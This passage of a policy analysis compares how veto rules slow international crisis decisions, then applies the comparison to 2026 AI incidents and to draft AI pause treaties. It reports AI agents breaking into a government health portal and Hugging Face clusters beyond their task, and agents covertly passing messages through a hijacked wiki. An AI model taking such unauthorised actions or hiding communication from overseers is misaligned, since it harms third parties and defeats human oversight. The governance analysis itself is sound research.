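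Investigators also needed time to establish who was responsible. The United States, which needed no other country's consent, imposed sanctions over NotPetya after about nine months and over WannaCry after about sixteen. If a single government with excellent intelligence needed that long, much of the EU's three-year delay had nothing to do with its voting rule. The rest was due to the lack of a legal framework, the exchange of secret evidence among more than two dozen governments, and any bargaining. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed because the EU does not publish when a member first proposes a name.

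In Syria, vetoes blocked a Security Council response even though there was both evidence and a proposal. President Bashar al-Assad's forces began shooting protesters in March 2011. The EU, where any of the 27 members could veto, sanctioned Syrian officials in May. Only five Security Council members had vetoes, but one of them, Russia, was Assad's ally, and on 4 October Russia and China vetoed the Council's first draft resolution. As veto-player theory predicts, how far apart the members' positions were mattered more than how many members could veto.

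The UN Security Council did act on chemical weapons in the Syrian war. After a chemical attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on 14 September that Syria should give up its chemical weapons. The Council adopted that plan unanimously on 27 September, 37 days after the attack. Russia could still have vetoed it, but a veto no longer guaranteed that Assad would avoid outside intervention.

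### Many vetoes and few in the Asian financial crisis

Unlike the Security Council and the EU, some national governments have almost no veto players. In *Institutions and Investors*, MacIntyre (2001) asked why investors pulled their money out of some Southeast Asian countries faster than others in 1997. Investors want a government to keep its commitments, but also to change course when circumstances demand it. Having more veto players makes the first easier and the second harder. MacIntyre argues that a severe shortage of either quality makes policy much riskier for investors, so risk is high with very few or very many veto players and lower in between.

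Thailand and Indonesia were near opposite extremes in how many actors could block a decision, as MacIntyre (1999) had argued. Thailand's quarrelsome coalition government struggled to close failing finance companies, some of which had ties to its own politicians. In Indonesia, President Suharto could decide alone. His government closed sixteen banks in November 1997, including one that belonged to one of his sons, but the son was soon back in business through another bank, so investors had little reason to trust the next announcement. The Philippines, where a president shared power with a two-chamber Congress, was in between and suffered less.

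The Indonesian half of the argument is more useful to a council facing an emergency because it is easy to forget. A body that can act overnight can also reverse itself overnight, so the people who have to carry out its orders may wait to see whether it does. But the evidence is thin. MacIntyre's comparison covers a handful of countries that also differed in debt, exchange rates and banking rules. It measures capital flight, so a government that made quick but poor decisions could still score badly. A government divided among parties is also only loosely similar to a council of sovereign states, where every member can act alone.

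### Agreement, cost and blame

Besides the voting rule, three things could explain why some decisions were fast and others slow. The simplest is that governments decide quickly when they agree on the aim. This fits NATO in 2001, the first Russia sanctions, and the quarrel of 2003, when the allies disagreed about the war itself. It does not explain the delay over the Belarus sanctions, because Cyprus accepted both the aim and the list of names and still refused. Agreement on the aim therefore seems close to necessary for a fast unanimous decision, but a member that agrees can still withhold its consent to obtain something else.

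One better explanation for delay is the burden a measure places on the governments that must approve it. Article 5 let each ally choose what help to give, and the first Russia sanctions packages avoided the most painful import bans. Both were approved quickly. The oil ban threatened Hungary's main source of supply and took a month. The early sanctions and the oil ban offer about as clean a comparison as these cases allow, because the same council decided both under the same rule during the same war, although by May the first shock had also worn off.

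The other is how much a holdout loses by waiting. Cyprus lost little while Belarusians went to prison, and Hungary lost little while Ukraine ran short of money. This fits the war-of-attrition model. In February 2022, by contrast, every government feared both Russia and its own voters' reaction, so a holdout would have lost support at home. The explanation is weaker for 2003, when France, Germany and Belgium held out even though doing so damaged an alliance they relied on, apparently because they cared more about the principle.

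Establishing blame caused part of the delay in the slowest case, the cyber sanctions. It does not explain the delays over Belarus or the Ukraine loans, where everybody knew who was responsible. Uncertainty about blame also does not always force a council to wait. NATO's ambassadors agreed on what they would do if the attack proved to be foreign before they had proof, while sympathy for the United States was at its height. Arland, Belmark and Corvia could have done the same on day 5 by agreeing to a shutdown that would start as soon as Arland's own tests confirmed the danger.

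The voting rule still matters because it determines whether a country that wants to block a decision, because of cost or disagreement, can do so. Cyprus could demand something in return for its signature only because the EU needed that signature, and Hungary alone could not have delayed the oil ban under a qualified majority.

### How the cases were chosen

People remember these cases because they were unusually fast or slow, so they are a poor guide to what normally happens. Suppose councils that need unanimity decide 80 out of 100 emergencies promptly, and councils that need a majority decide 95. Someone who picks three fast and three slow examples from each group will get two lists that look the same, without any sign of the 15-case difference.

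The list also has no proper comparison group. It contains no emergency in which a council of states voted by qualified majority on a measure of this kind. The only decision here that no government could veto was the WHO's declaration, which concerned a disease. Several cases involve the same governments, so Hungary's conduct counts three times. Like the data on EU laws, the list omits cases in which nobody proposed anything because a veto was certain.

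The starting dates are also unreliable, because officials often wait to propose a measure until they know it will pass, which makes the formal decision look quick. If the Commission had proposed the oil ban in March 2022, Hungary might have held out for three months instead of one, or the shock of the invasion might have led member states to approve it in a week.

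## Would approval requirements slow the response to an AI incident?

None of these emergencies involved AI. But in 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers several times, once through an Australian government website, and nobody had to wait for a council of states to vote before responding. These incidents suggest that vetoes matter little in most of the early steps of a response, because a government needs nobody's permission to warn other countries or protect its own networks. Vetoes are more likely to matter for containment, because a government that hosts the company or its servers can refuse to act.

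### An intrusion in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing internally got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent read some non-public files, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

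| Period in 2026 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | nobody noticed until OpenAI reviewed billions of past test and training runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI checked its findings, then emailed Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | the news travelled from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | OpenAI briefed officials, and the prime minister announced the breach |

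OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to a mailbox meant for tips from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They began to check it only after a weekend had passed, and told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026)). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By then the company had known about the breach for about three weeks.

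Australia closed the portal, moved the data to a safer system, set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation on its own authority (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). It spent none of the 97 days waiting for another government's approval. But it did need OpenAI's help. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until the company briefed them on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

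### An intrusion at Hugging Face

An intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, moved much faster. OpenAI's models carried out the attack from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours.

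On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, but realised that its own models were responsible only on 20 July, when it asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

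The attack had therefore been over for a week before anyone could have told a government who was behind it. The two companies contained it, and a joint order from several governments would have arrived too late to help.

### The company's report

A response usually depends on a company reporting what it has found, and the company doesn't need any government's approval to report. The delay at this step comes from weak or missing duties to report.

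California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat (Brookings). State officials may, but don't have to, pass the report to the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law does not list foreign governments among the recipients. If an incident began in California and did damage in Australia, news of it could stop at any of these steps without anyone casting a veto.

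In the EU, companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that gives a company five days to report a cybersecurity breach. The limit is fifteen days if a model has seriously damaged people's health, their rights, their property or the environment.

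Often no deadline applies, because the rules mostly take effect only after someone has been harmed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that under SB 53 the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then it may be too late to prevent the harm. They contrast this with the International Health Regulations, which require a single case of smallpox to be reported at once.

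Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to each other, leaving about 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, it was unclear which deadline applied, if any, because nobody could show measurable harm. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but the Commission will not say when. The EU's reporting duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never released.

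If OpenAI had been under a 15-day deadline from 12 August, Australia would have learned of the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Australian officials thought it unlikely that the company had broken any law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, and the government is now planning stricter reporting rules. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

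### When one EU country acts first

A government that learns of an incident can usually investigate and act at home without asking anyone. The harder question in the EU, where products move freely between countries, is what happens in the other 26. The AI Act lets one country act provisionally and gives the others a fixed period to object. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the procedure:

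1. A national authority that finds an AI system in breach of the Act orders its operator to fix or withdraw it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be at most 15 working days.
2. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
3. The others have three months to object. If neither they nor the Commission object, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must restrict the system too.
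4. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission decides within six months of the notification. The first country must withdraw its measure if the Commission rules against it. Otherwise, every country must follow.

For practices the Act bans, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the Commission's decision. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change any of these limits.

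No country has a veto here. An objection leaves the first country's ban in place and can delay the other countries' duty to follow by at most three months, or by 30 days for a banned practice. Silence counts as agreement, as it does in the tacit acceptance of shipping rules. But the procedure is slow. If the operator uses its full 15 working days, a measure takes about 16 weeks to apply across the EU without an objection and up to 29 weeks with one. The first country can protect itself much sooner, because it may give the operator a shorter deadline.

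Until December 2027, when the Act's requirements for high-risk systems start to apply, national authorities can use the procedure mainly against banned practices and breaches of transparency rules.

The July amendments also removed many of the most important systems from national enforcement. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the AI Office alone enforces the Act for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for those that are part of very large online platforms. A national authority worried about such a system can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The AI Office must notify the national authorities before ordering a withdrawal, but it doesn't need their consent.

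This removes the risk that national authorities will disagree, but it makes the response depend on one office. The AI Office has also had powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In serious cases, it can ask a company to withdraw a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). But the unit that supervises the riskiest models is small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that it grow to at least 160 staff by 2030. An overloaded office could cause as much delay as an authority that withholds approval, and changing the voting rule would not help.

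### Warning other governments

Nobody can veto a warning from one government to another. But governments have to agree in advance on a channel and on which incidents are serious enough to report, which between two countries requires unanimity.

The United States and China took about three years to agree in principle on an emergency channel for AI incidents. They first held high-level talks on AI dangers in 2023, and Chinese leaders seemed to want such a channel. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Trump administration then showed little interest until spring 2026, when Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic, alarmed both governments. Each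 side in turn was able to delay the channel just by losing interest.

In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on what they call "super intelligence". The White House announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a message or what the message should contain, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. Shortly before the next talks, in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of establishing the channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

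Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need a shared threshold and technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

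Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) proposes a wider network of national AI safety institutes that would be legally required to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crosses a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements that oblige each to respond as far as its domestic powers allow. Every participant would have to consent to join, but nobody would then vote on individual warnings.

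The proposal would shorten only the delay after an institute learns of an incident. Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the Medicare breach on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email. A 48-hour limit would have required it to warn the other institutes by 21 September about a breach that had happened in June. The network would be much more useful if companies also had to report to it directly.

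### Agreeing on how serious it is

Once several governments know about an incident, they may need to decide whether it calls for a joint response. Gomez and colleagues designed a sequence of eight criteria for making this decision, with three possible results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means governments should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

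Assessors first check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls in an excluded category, such as military use. Some events, including the theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its system, then go straight to escalation even if nobody has been harmed yet. For the rest, assessors consider similar past incidents, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible, and a final criterion covers near misses.

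Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and classified five as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI and less well for harm that builds up gradually. In one case, xAI's chatbot Grok generated sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image alone might rank low on a five-point severity scale, and the case qualified for escalation only when the researchers assessed the images together. Even then, it scored no more than 3 in any category under the scale's numerical definitions.

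The proposal does not specify who would apply the criteria, a choice that would greatly affect delay. If all governments had to agree on the result, one that wanted to protect its company could dispute the cause, claim a military exemption or insist on a severity of 3. If any affected government could classify the incident alone, these objections would cause no delay, though some governments might raise too many alarms. A false alarm at this stage would lead only to a few unnecessary meetings, so there is little reason to require unanimity. The short list of events that lead straight to escalation also reduces delay, because it leaves governments less to argue about.

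### Stopping the system

Containment is the step at which a government may really need another's consent. The Grok incident began in December 2025, and according to Just Security, major jurisdictions responded within days, each under its own law:

- Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok.
- Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok.
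- Brazil's chief prosecutor called for X to stop the images within five days.
- The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents.
- California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

Each of these governments could act without anyone's permission, but none could stop the images worldwide. xAI blocked them only in places where they were illegal. A ban in Indonesia kept users there from seeing them on Grok, but it could not stop a user in another country from making such images of an Indonesian.

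Just Security blames a lack of infrastructure for rapid coordination, not a lack of political will. That seems only partly right. The governments already knew about the images, so they would have learned little from exchanging data faster. They lacked authority over a company in another country, and a notification agreement would not have given it to them.

In the invented incident, suppose the agents do 10 units of damage a day in Corvia. Corvia can prevent 6 of them by blocking traffic from Belmark's data centres, but losing the connection does 2 units of harm. If Belmark refuses to switch the agents off, Corvia therefore loses 6 units a day with the block and 10 without it. It would lose nothing if Belmark switched them off. Better defences would reduce Corvia's losses from a refusal, and so reduce Belmark's power over it.

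A host state's refusal is like a veto in some respects, but it is harder to remove. Even if the other countries abolished unanimity and outvoted Belmark, the agents would still be running in Belmark's data centres. The host also doesn't have to vote against anything or explain itself, because the system keeps running if it does nothing.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) explain why the two most important hosts might refuse. The United States has little reason to let an international agreement constrain its companies when it can regulate them itself. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights. These are objections to binding agreements in general, so either government might still choose to help in a particular emergency.

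A host's refusal matters less when the company is willing to stop its system. In the Australian and Hugging Face cases, OpenAI did not want its agents to break into anything, so nobody had to force it to stop them. A refusal matters more when the company wants to keep the system running or disputes the evidence. xAI was offering Grok's image generator to users as a product, which is probably why it did no more than each country's law required.

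Other governments can also put pressure on the company directly. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it doesn't need permission from the company's home government. This pressure works best on companies that earn a lot in Europe, and better on products than on internal agents, since withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop an agent that was never on sale there.

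### How fast a joint decision would have to be

The table sets the AI incidents beside some of the decisions described earlier.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models gain administrator access at Hugging Face | under 13 hours |
| NATO invokes Article 5 | under 16 hours |
| WHO declares an Ebola emergency after proposing it | 2 days |
| The whole attack on Hugging Face | 4 days |
| EU agrees to ban Russian oil | 30 days |
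| EU agrees to sanction Belarusian officials | 49 days |
| OpenAI's agents use the German wiki | about 2 months |
| EU approves its €90 billion loan to Ukraine | 125 days |

NATO's decision in 2001 was among the fastest unanimous decisions on record, but it took longer than the agents needed to gain control of Hugging Face's clusters. Majority voting would also have been too slow. In incidents that last hours or a few days, the company, the victim or a national authority has to act first, and a council can only deal with the consequences.

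A veto can do more harm when an incident lasts for weeks. If the agents on the wiki had been attacking hospitals, a 30-day argument like the one over Russian oil would have taken up half of the two-month incident. Detection matters just as much in such a case, because a council can't start debating an incident until someone notices it.

Vetoes also seem to matter little partly because every other step is currently so slow. In Australia, 92 days passed before the prime minister's office knew about the breach. If a joint measure had then taken 30 days to negotiate, the negotiation would have accounted for about a quarter of the total. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that the Hugging Face intrusion was detected in about a week. If OpenAI had noticed the Australian breach within a week and reported it within two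 days, and officials had passed the news on in one, the same negotiation would have made up three quarters of the total. Better reporting rules are the first thing to fix, but each improvement would increase the share of the delay caused by the remaining vetoes.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a serious crisis to "weaken vetoes" because the consequences of inaction become too serious. That fits the first sanctions on Russia in 2022, which all 27 EU governments approved within a day, but not cases in which the holdout was far from the harm, such as Hungary's block on the loan to Ukraine. Even the WannaCry attack of 2017, which they credit with strengthening national cyber authorities, led to joint EU sanctions only after more than three years. An AI incident would probably weaken the host's resistance only if it also threatened the host or the company's business there.

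Their practical advice does not depend on that prediction. They want governments to prepare treaty texts and agree on "red lines" before a crisis, give AI safety institutes formal powers in an emergency, and build technical means of shutting models down. Each government would also define in its own law when it could use emergency powers.

Belmark, for example, could pass a law letting its safety institute suspend an agent for 72 hours once two laboratories have linked the agent to attacks on hospitals. Belmark's ministers would consent by passing the law, before they knew whose company would suffer, so Corvia would not have to bargain with them during an attack. They could still repeal the law or pressure the institute, but either would be harder to hide than not answering Corvia's request.

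## Would approval requirements slow an AI pause?

An AI pause takes at least four joint decisions, while responding to an incident may take only one. Governments have to bring the pause into force, tighten its limits as the technology changes, investigate suspected cheating, and eventually lift the limits. A veto can delay any of the first three decisions, but a veto on lifting the limits makes the pause last longer.

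No such pause exists, so the evidence comes from draft treaties, older arms control agreements and government statements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains an unusually complete draft treaty. They want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Their draft would ban any training run (the computation that creates or modifies a model) of more than 10^24 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times that many to train its V3 model.

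### Neither government wants a pause

The United States and China develop most of the leading AI systems, and in September 2026 both rejected a slowdown. That month a former Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction spread widely online, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their calls for the two countries to coordinate. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering". According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), the calls for coordination also looked to China like an attempt to protect the American lead.

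The two positions differ. At a White House summit on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Xi made a similar appeal in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump has said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's word for AI in general, though he also said "we have to be careful" (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

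The Shenzhen talks produced one relevant agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but it did not appear in any written statement. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the agreement had nothing to do with US-China competition, and Washington had tightened limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

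In veto-player terms, both governments prefer the status quo, which has no limit, so removing either one's veto would not start a pause. Xi's appeals don't change this, because a government can want AI under human control and still want it to be more capable.

### If an incident changed their minds

A serious incident might persuade both governments to limit training runs, but they would probably want different limits. Suppose the largest training runs use 10^27 operations, and after the incident one government wants a limit of 10^24 and the other wants 10^26. The second government's preferred limit is one power of ten below the status quo, so it will accept only limits less than one power of ten from 10^26. The strictest limit the two could agree on is just above 10^25, about ten times looser than the first government wants.

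That limit would then be stuck in the gridlock interval between the two governments' preferred limits, and it would weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After a little over two years, a run of 10^25 operations would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations when the treaty began. The reluctant government would not want a tighter limit until then. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient.

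The draft's governing body, the Executive Council, starts with only the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues argue that having few members makes the agreement more responsive. Fewer members does mean less waiting for slow ministries, but it doesn't help when the two members disagree, and their views may well be further apart than those of any other two governments. If so, adding governments with views between theirs would not change the range of possible deals.

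### Waiting for 44 states

A treaty's own ratification rules can also keep it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until all 44 listed states, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, have ratified it. In August 1996 India blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, which worked by consensus. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it the next month by 158 votes to 3.

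Changing the forum stopped India from vetoing the text, but India can still block entry into force because it is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty. The treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. India has never signed it, the US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and took effect 66 days after they signed it. The shorter list of required ratifications can't explain the whole difference, because the treaty also restricted the three countries less by letting them continue testing underground.

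The long wait for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to enter into force has also done less damage than it might have. From 1999 to 2024, North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion, and an international network of sensors already operates. But on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force. An informal AI pause would suffer more from a lack of inspections, because no instrument detects training runs the way seismographs detect nuclear explosions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that secret data centres may be hard to detect and that developers can spread a large run over many small sites.

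The deadlines in the draft by Scher and colleagues, including 120 days for registering large groups of chips, start when it enters into force, but no article specifies which states must ratify it first. Requiring only the United States and China to ratify would avoid the test-ban problem. Even then, if the pause were a treaty, 34 of the 100 US senators could block US ratification. The staged approach in the draft's appendix might reduce the delay. It begins with a joint declaration and later has the two countries notify each other of major training runs before they start.

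### Starting with the countries that make chips

Supporters of a pause answer the test-ban precedent by arguing that the few countries able to make the specialised chips needed for training could form a coalition and start without everyone else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among the states where companies make the latest AI chips. These states could require every chip to have features that reveal its location or stop users from joining many chips into the large clusters needed for advanced training.

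The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A small country that stayed out of the coalition would struggle to buy chips, so its refusal would matter much less than India's refusal to join the test ban.

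The argument is weaker when applied to China, which has an emerging chip industry of its own. Scher and colleagues also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, which are powerful Nvidia AI chips, into China. By their figures, 100,000 of these chips working together could complete a run of 10^24 operations in under three hours. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without wider enforcement, they estimate that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

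A chip coalition wouldn't have to wait for dozens of states, but each supplier it can't replace would still have a veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that no single state has a full domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. If the coalition depends on ASML's machines, for example, the Netherlands can hold out for better terms.

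### A lower limit that lasts thirty days

Once the pause is in force, the Executive Council makes decisions by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body that handles daily administration. If waiting would create a security risk, that body's Director-General can act alone to change the limit on training, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring, or the list of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless every Council member approves it.

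Suppose a new technique makes models trained with 10^23 operations as capable as those that previously needed 10^24. On day 0 the Director-General cuts the limit from 10^24 to 10^23. One Council member approves, and the other asks for more evidence. On day 30 the limit goes back to 10^24, even though the second member never voted against the lower limit.

The emergency power is still useful during those 30 days. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 1.2 days on 10,000 H100s. If the old limit had stayed in place while the Council negotiated for 30 days, which is how long the EU took to agree on its ban on Russian oil, a company with that many chips could have finished 25 such runs.

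Another article makes the lapse on day 30 less serious than it looks, because its veto over new runs favours whichever government is more cautious. Any run above 10^22 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side can refuse. The member that wanted the lower limit can therefore refuse every new run between 10^23 and 10^24. The other member might retaliate by refusing all runs above 10^22, but that would make the pause stricter.

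Runs that the inspectors approved before day 0 could probably resume. If a company with 1,000 H100s had completed 40% of a 10^24-operation run when the limit changed, it could finish the rest by about day 37. The technical body can order a halt if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, but either Council member can veto that order.

Research has no such safeguard. If the Director-General restricts work on the new technique and one member withholds approval, researchers may publish it after day 30, and restoring the restriction later would not undo the spread of that knowledge. An urgent restriction on research would be safer if it continued until both members agreed to lift it, though one cautious government could then block harmless work for years.

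The draft doesn't make clear whether a Council member can veto an urgent change within the 30 days. The article on urgent changes suggests not, but its notes say that any member can veto the technical body's decisions. If that includes urgent changes, the lower limit could last only a few hours. It is also unclear whether the Director-General could announce the same change again on day 31. If so, the lower limit could continue indefinitely, and the Council could dismiss the Director-General only if both members agreed.

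Appointing the Director-General also requires both members' consent, and the draft has no fallback if they can't agree on a successor. A government that disliked the emergency power could block appointments and leave the post empty, much as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body.

### Can a Council member block an inspection of itself?

Under the draft, any party can request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The draft doesn't bar Council members from voting on inspections of their own territory, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own soil. Together, they could order one in any other member country.

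Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention the accused state has no vote, and only a large majority can stop an inspection.

The veto matters mainly for secret sites, because both countries would accept continuous monitoring at declared ones. They would also keep using satellites and spies, and would receive everything the technical body learned. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are less sure about sites with 1,000. A secret site with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in 11.7 days.

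Time would be short even if nobody objected. If the accuser first asks for an explanation, the accused government has five days to give one. Once the Council approves an inspection, the government has another 24 hours to open the site. These two steps could take six days, and by then 1,000 chips could be halfway through the run.

Although a visit by inspectors needs the consent of both governments, much harsher measures need no advance approval. If a party has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, it may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. Under the draft, these are a last resort, and countries should try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but if a Council member carried out the action, it could presumably block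 a finding against itself.

The threat of such an action might persuade an accused government to let the inspectors in, as in Voeten's model of states that can act outside the Security Council. But a threat of air strikes between the United States and China is hard to believe, because both have nuclear weapons. A threat of sabotage is more credible, though carrying it out could start a wider conflict over a suspicion that inspectors might have resolved in a day.

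Excluding the accused member from the vote would be better. On a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone, but the draft already limits the potential for harassment by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country.

### The same treaty with majority voting

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, shares much of its wording with the previous draft but uses a different voting rule. It accompanies a 2025 book that argues for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The treaty's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. If the council can't reach consensus on changes to the limits within 24 hours, it decides by majority.

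| Decision | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an urgent change after 30 days | both Council members | a majority of those voting |
| Allow a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | both countries' inspectors | the agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval |
| Inspect a suspected site | both Council members | a majority of the council |
| Appoint the Director-General | both Council members | two thirds of the council |
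| Amend the main text | both Council members | every party |
| Take protective action | any party alone | any party alone |

With majority voting, one government could not have ended the lower limit on day 30 by withholding approval. But majority voting doesn't make every part of this draft faster or stricter. Silence counts as approval for training runs, so an overworked agency could let a dangerous one through, though it may give notice that it needs more time. Amendments would also be much harder, since any party could block one, while the other draft needs only two governments to agree.

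The larger problem is that the United States and China might not accept a council in which they had only two of the 15 votes. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to join an agreement only if it serves their security and economic interests. If the two joined but ignored a decision that went against them, the other members could do little, because most advanced AI development takes place in those two countries. The consensus rule seems more realistic for deciding on limits, but the need to win powerful countries' support is a weaker reason to let a government block an inspection of itself.

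### Letting safety institutes order a pause

Governments could instead agree in advance to a pause whenever experts find a model too dangerous. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty under which developers that use more than a certain amount of computation for training would have to submit to audits. A network of national AI safety institutes would set that threshold and judge the audit results. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure its developer paused.

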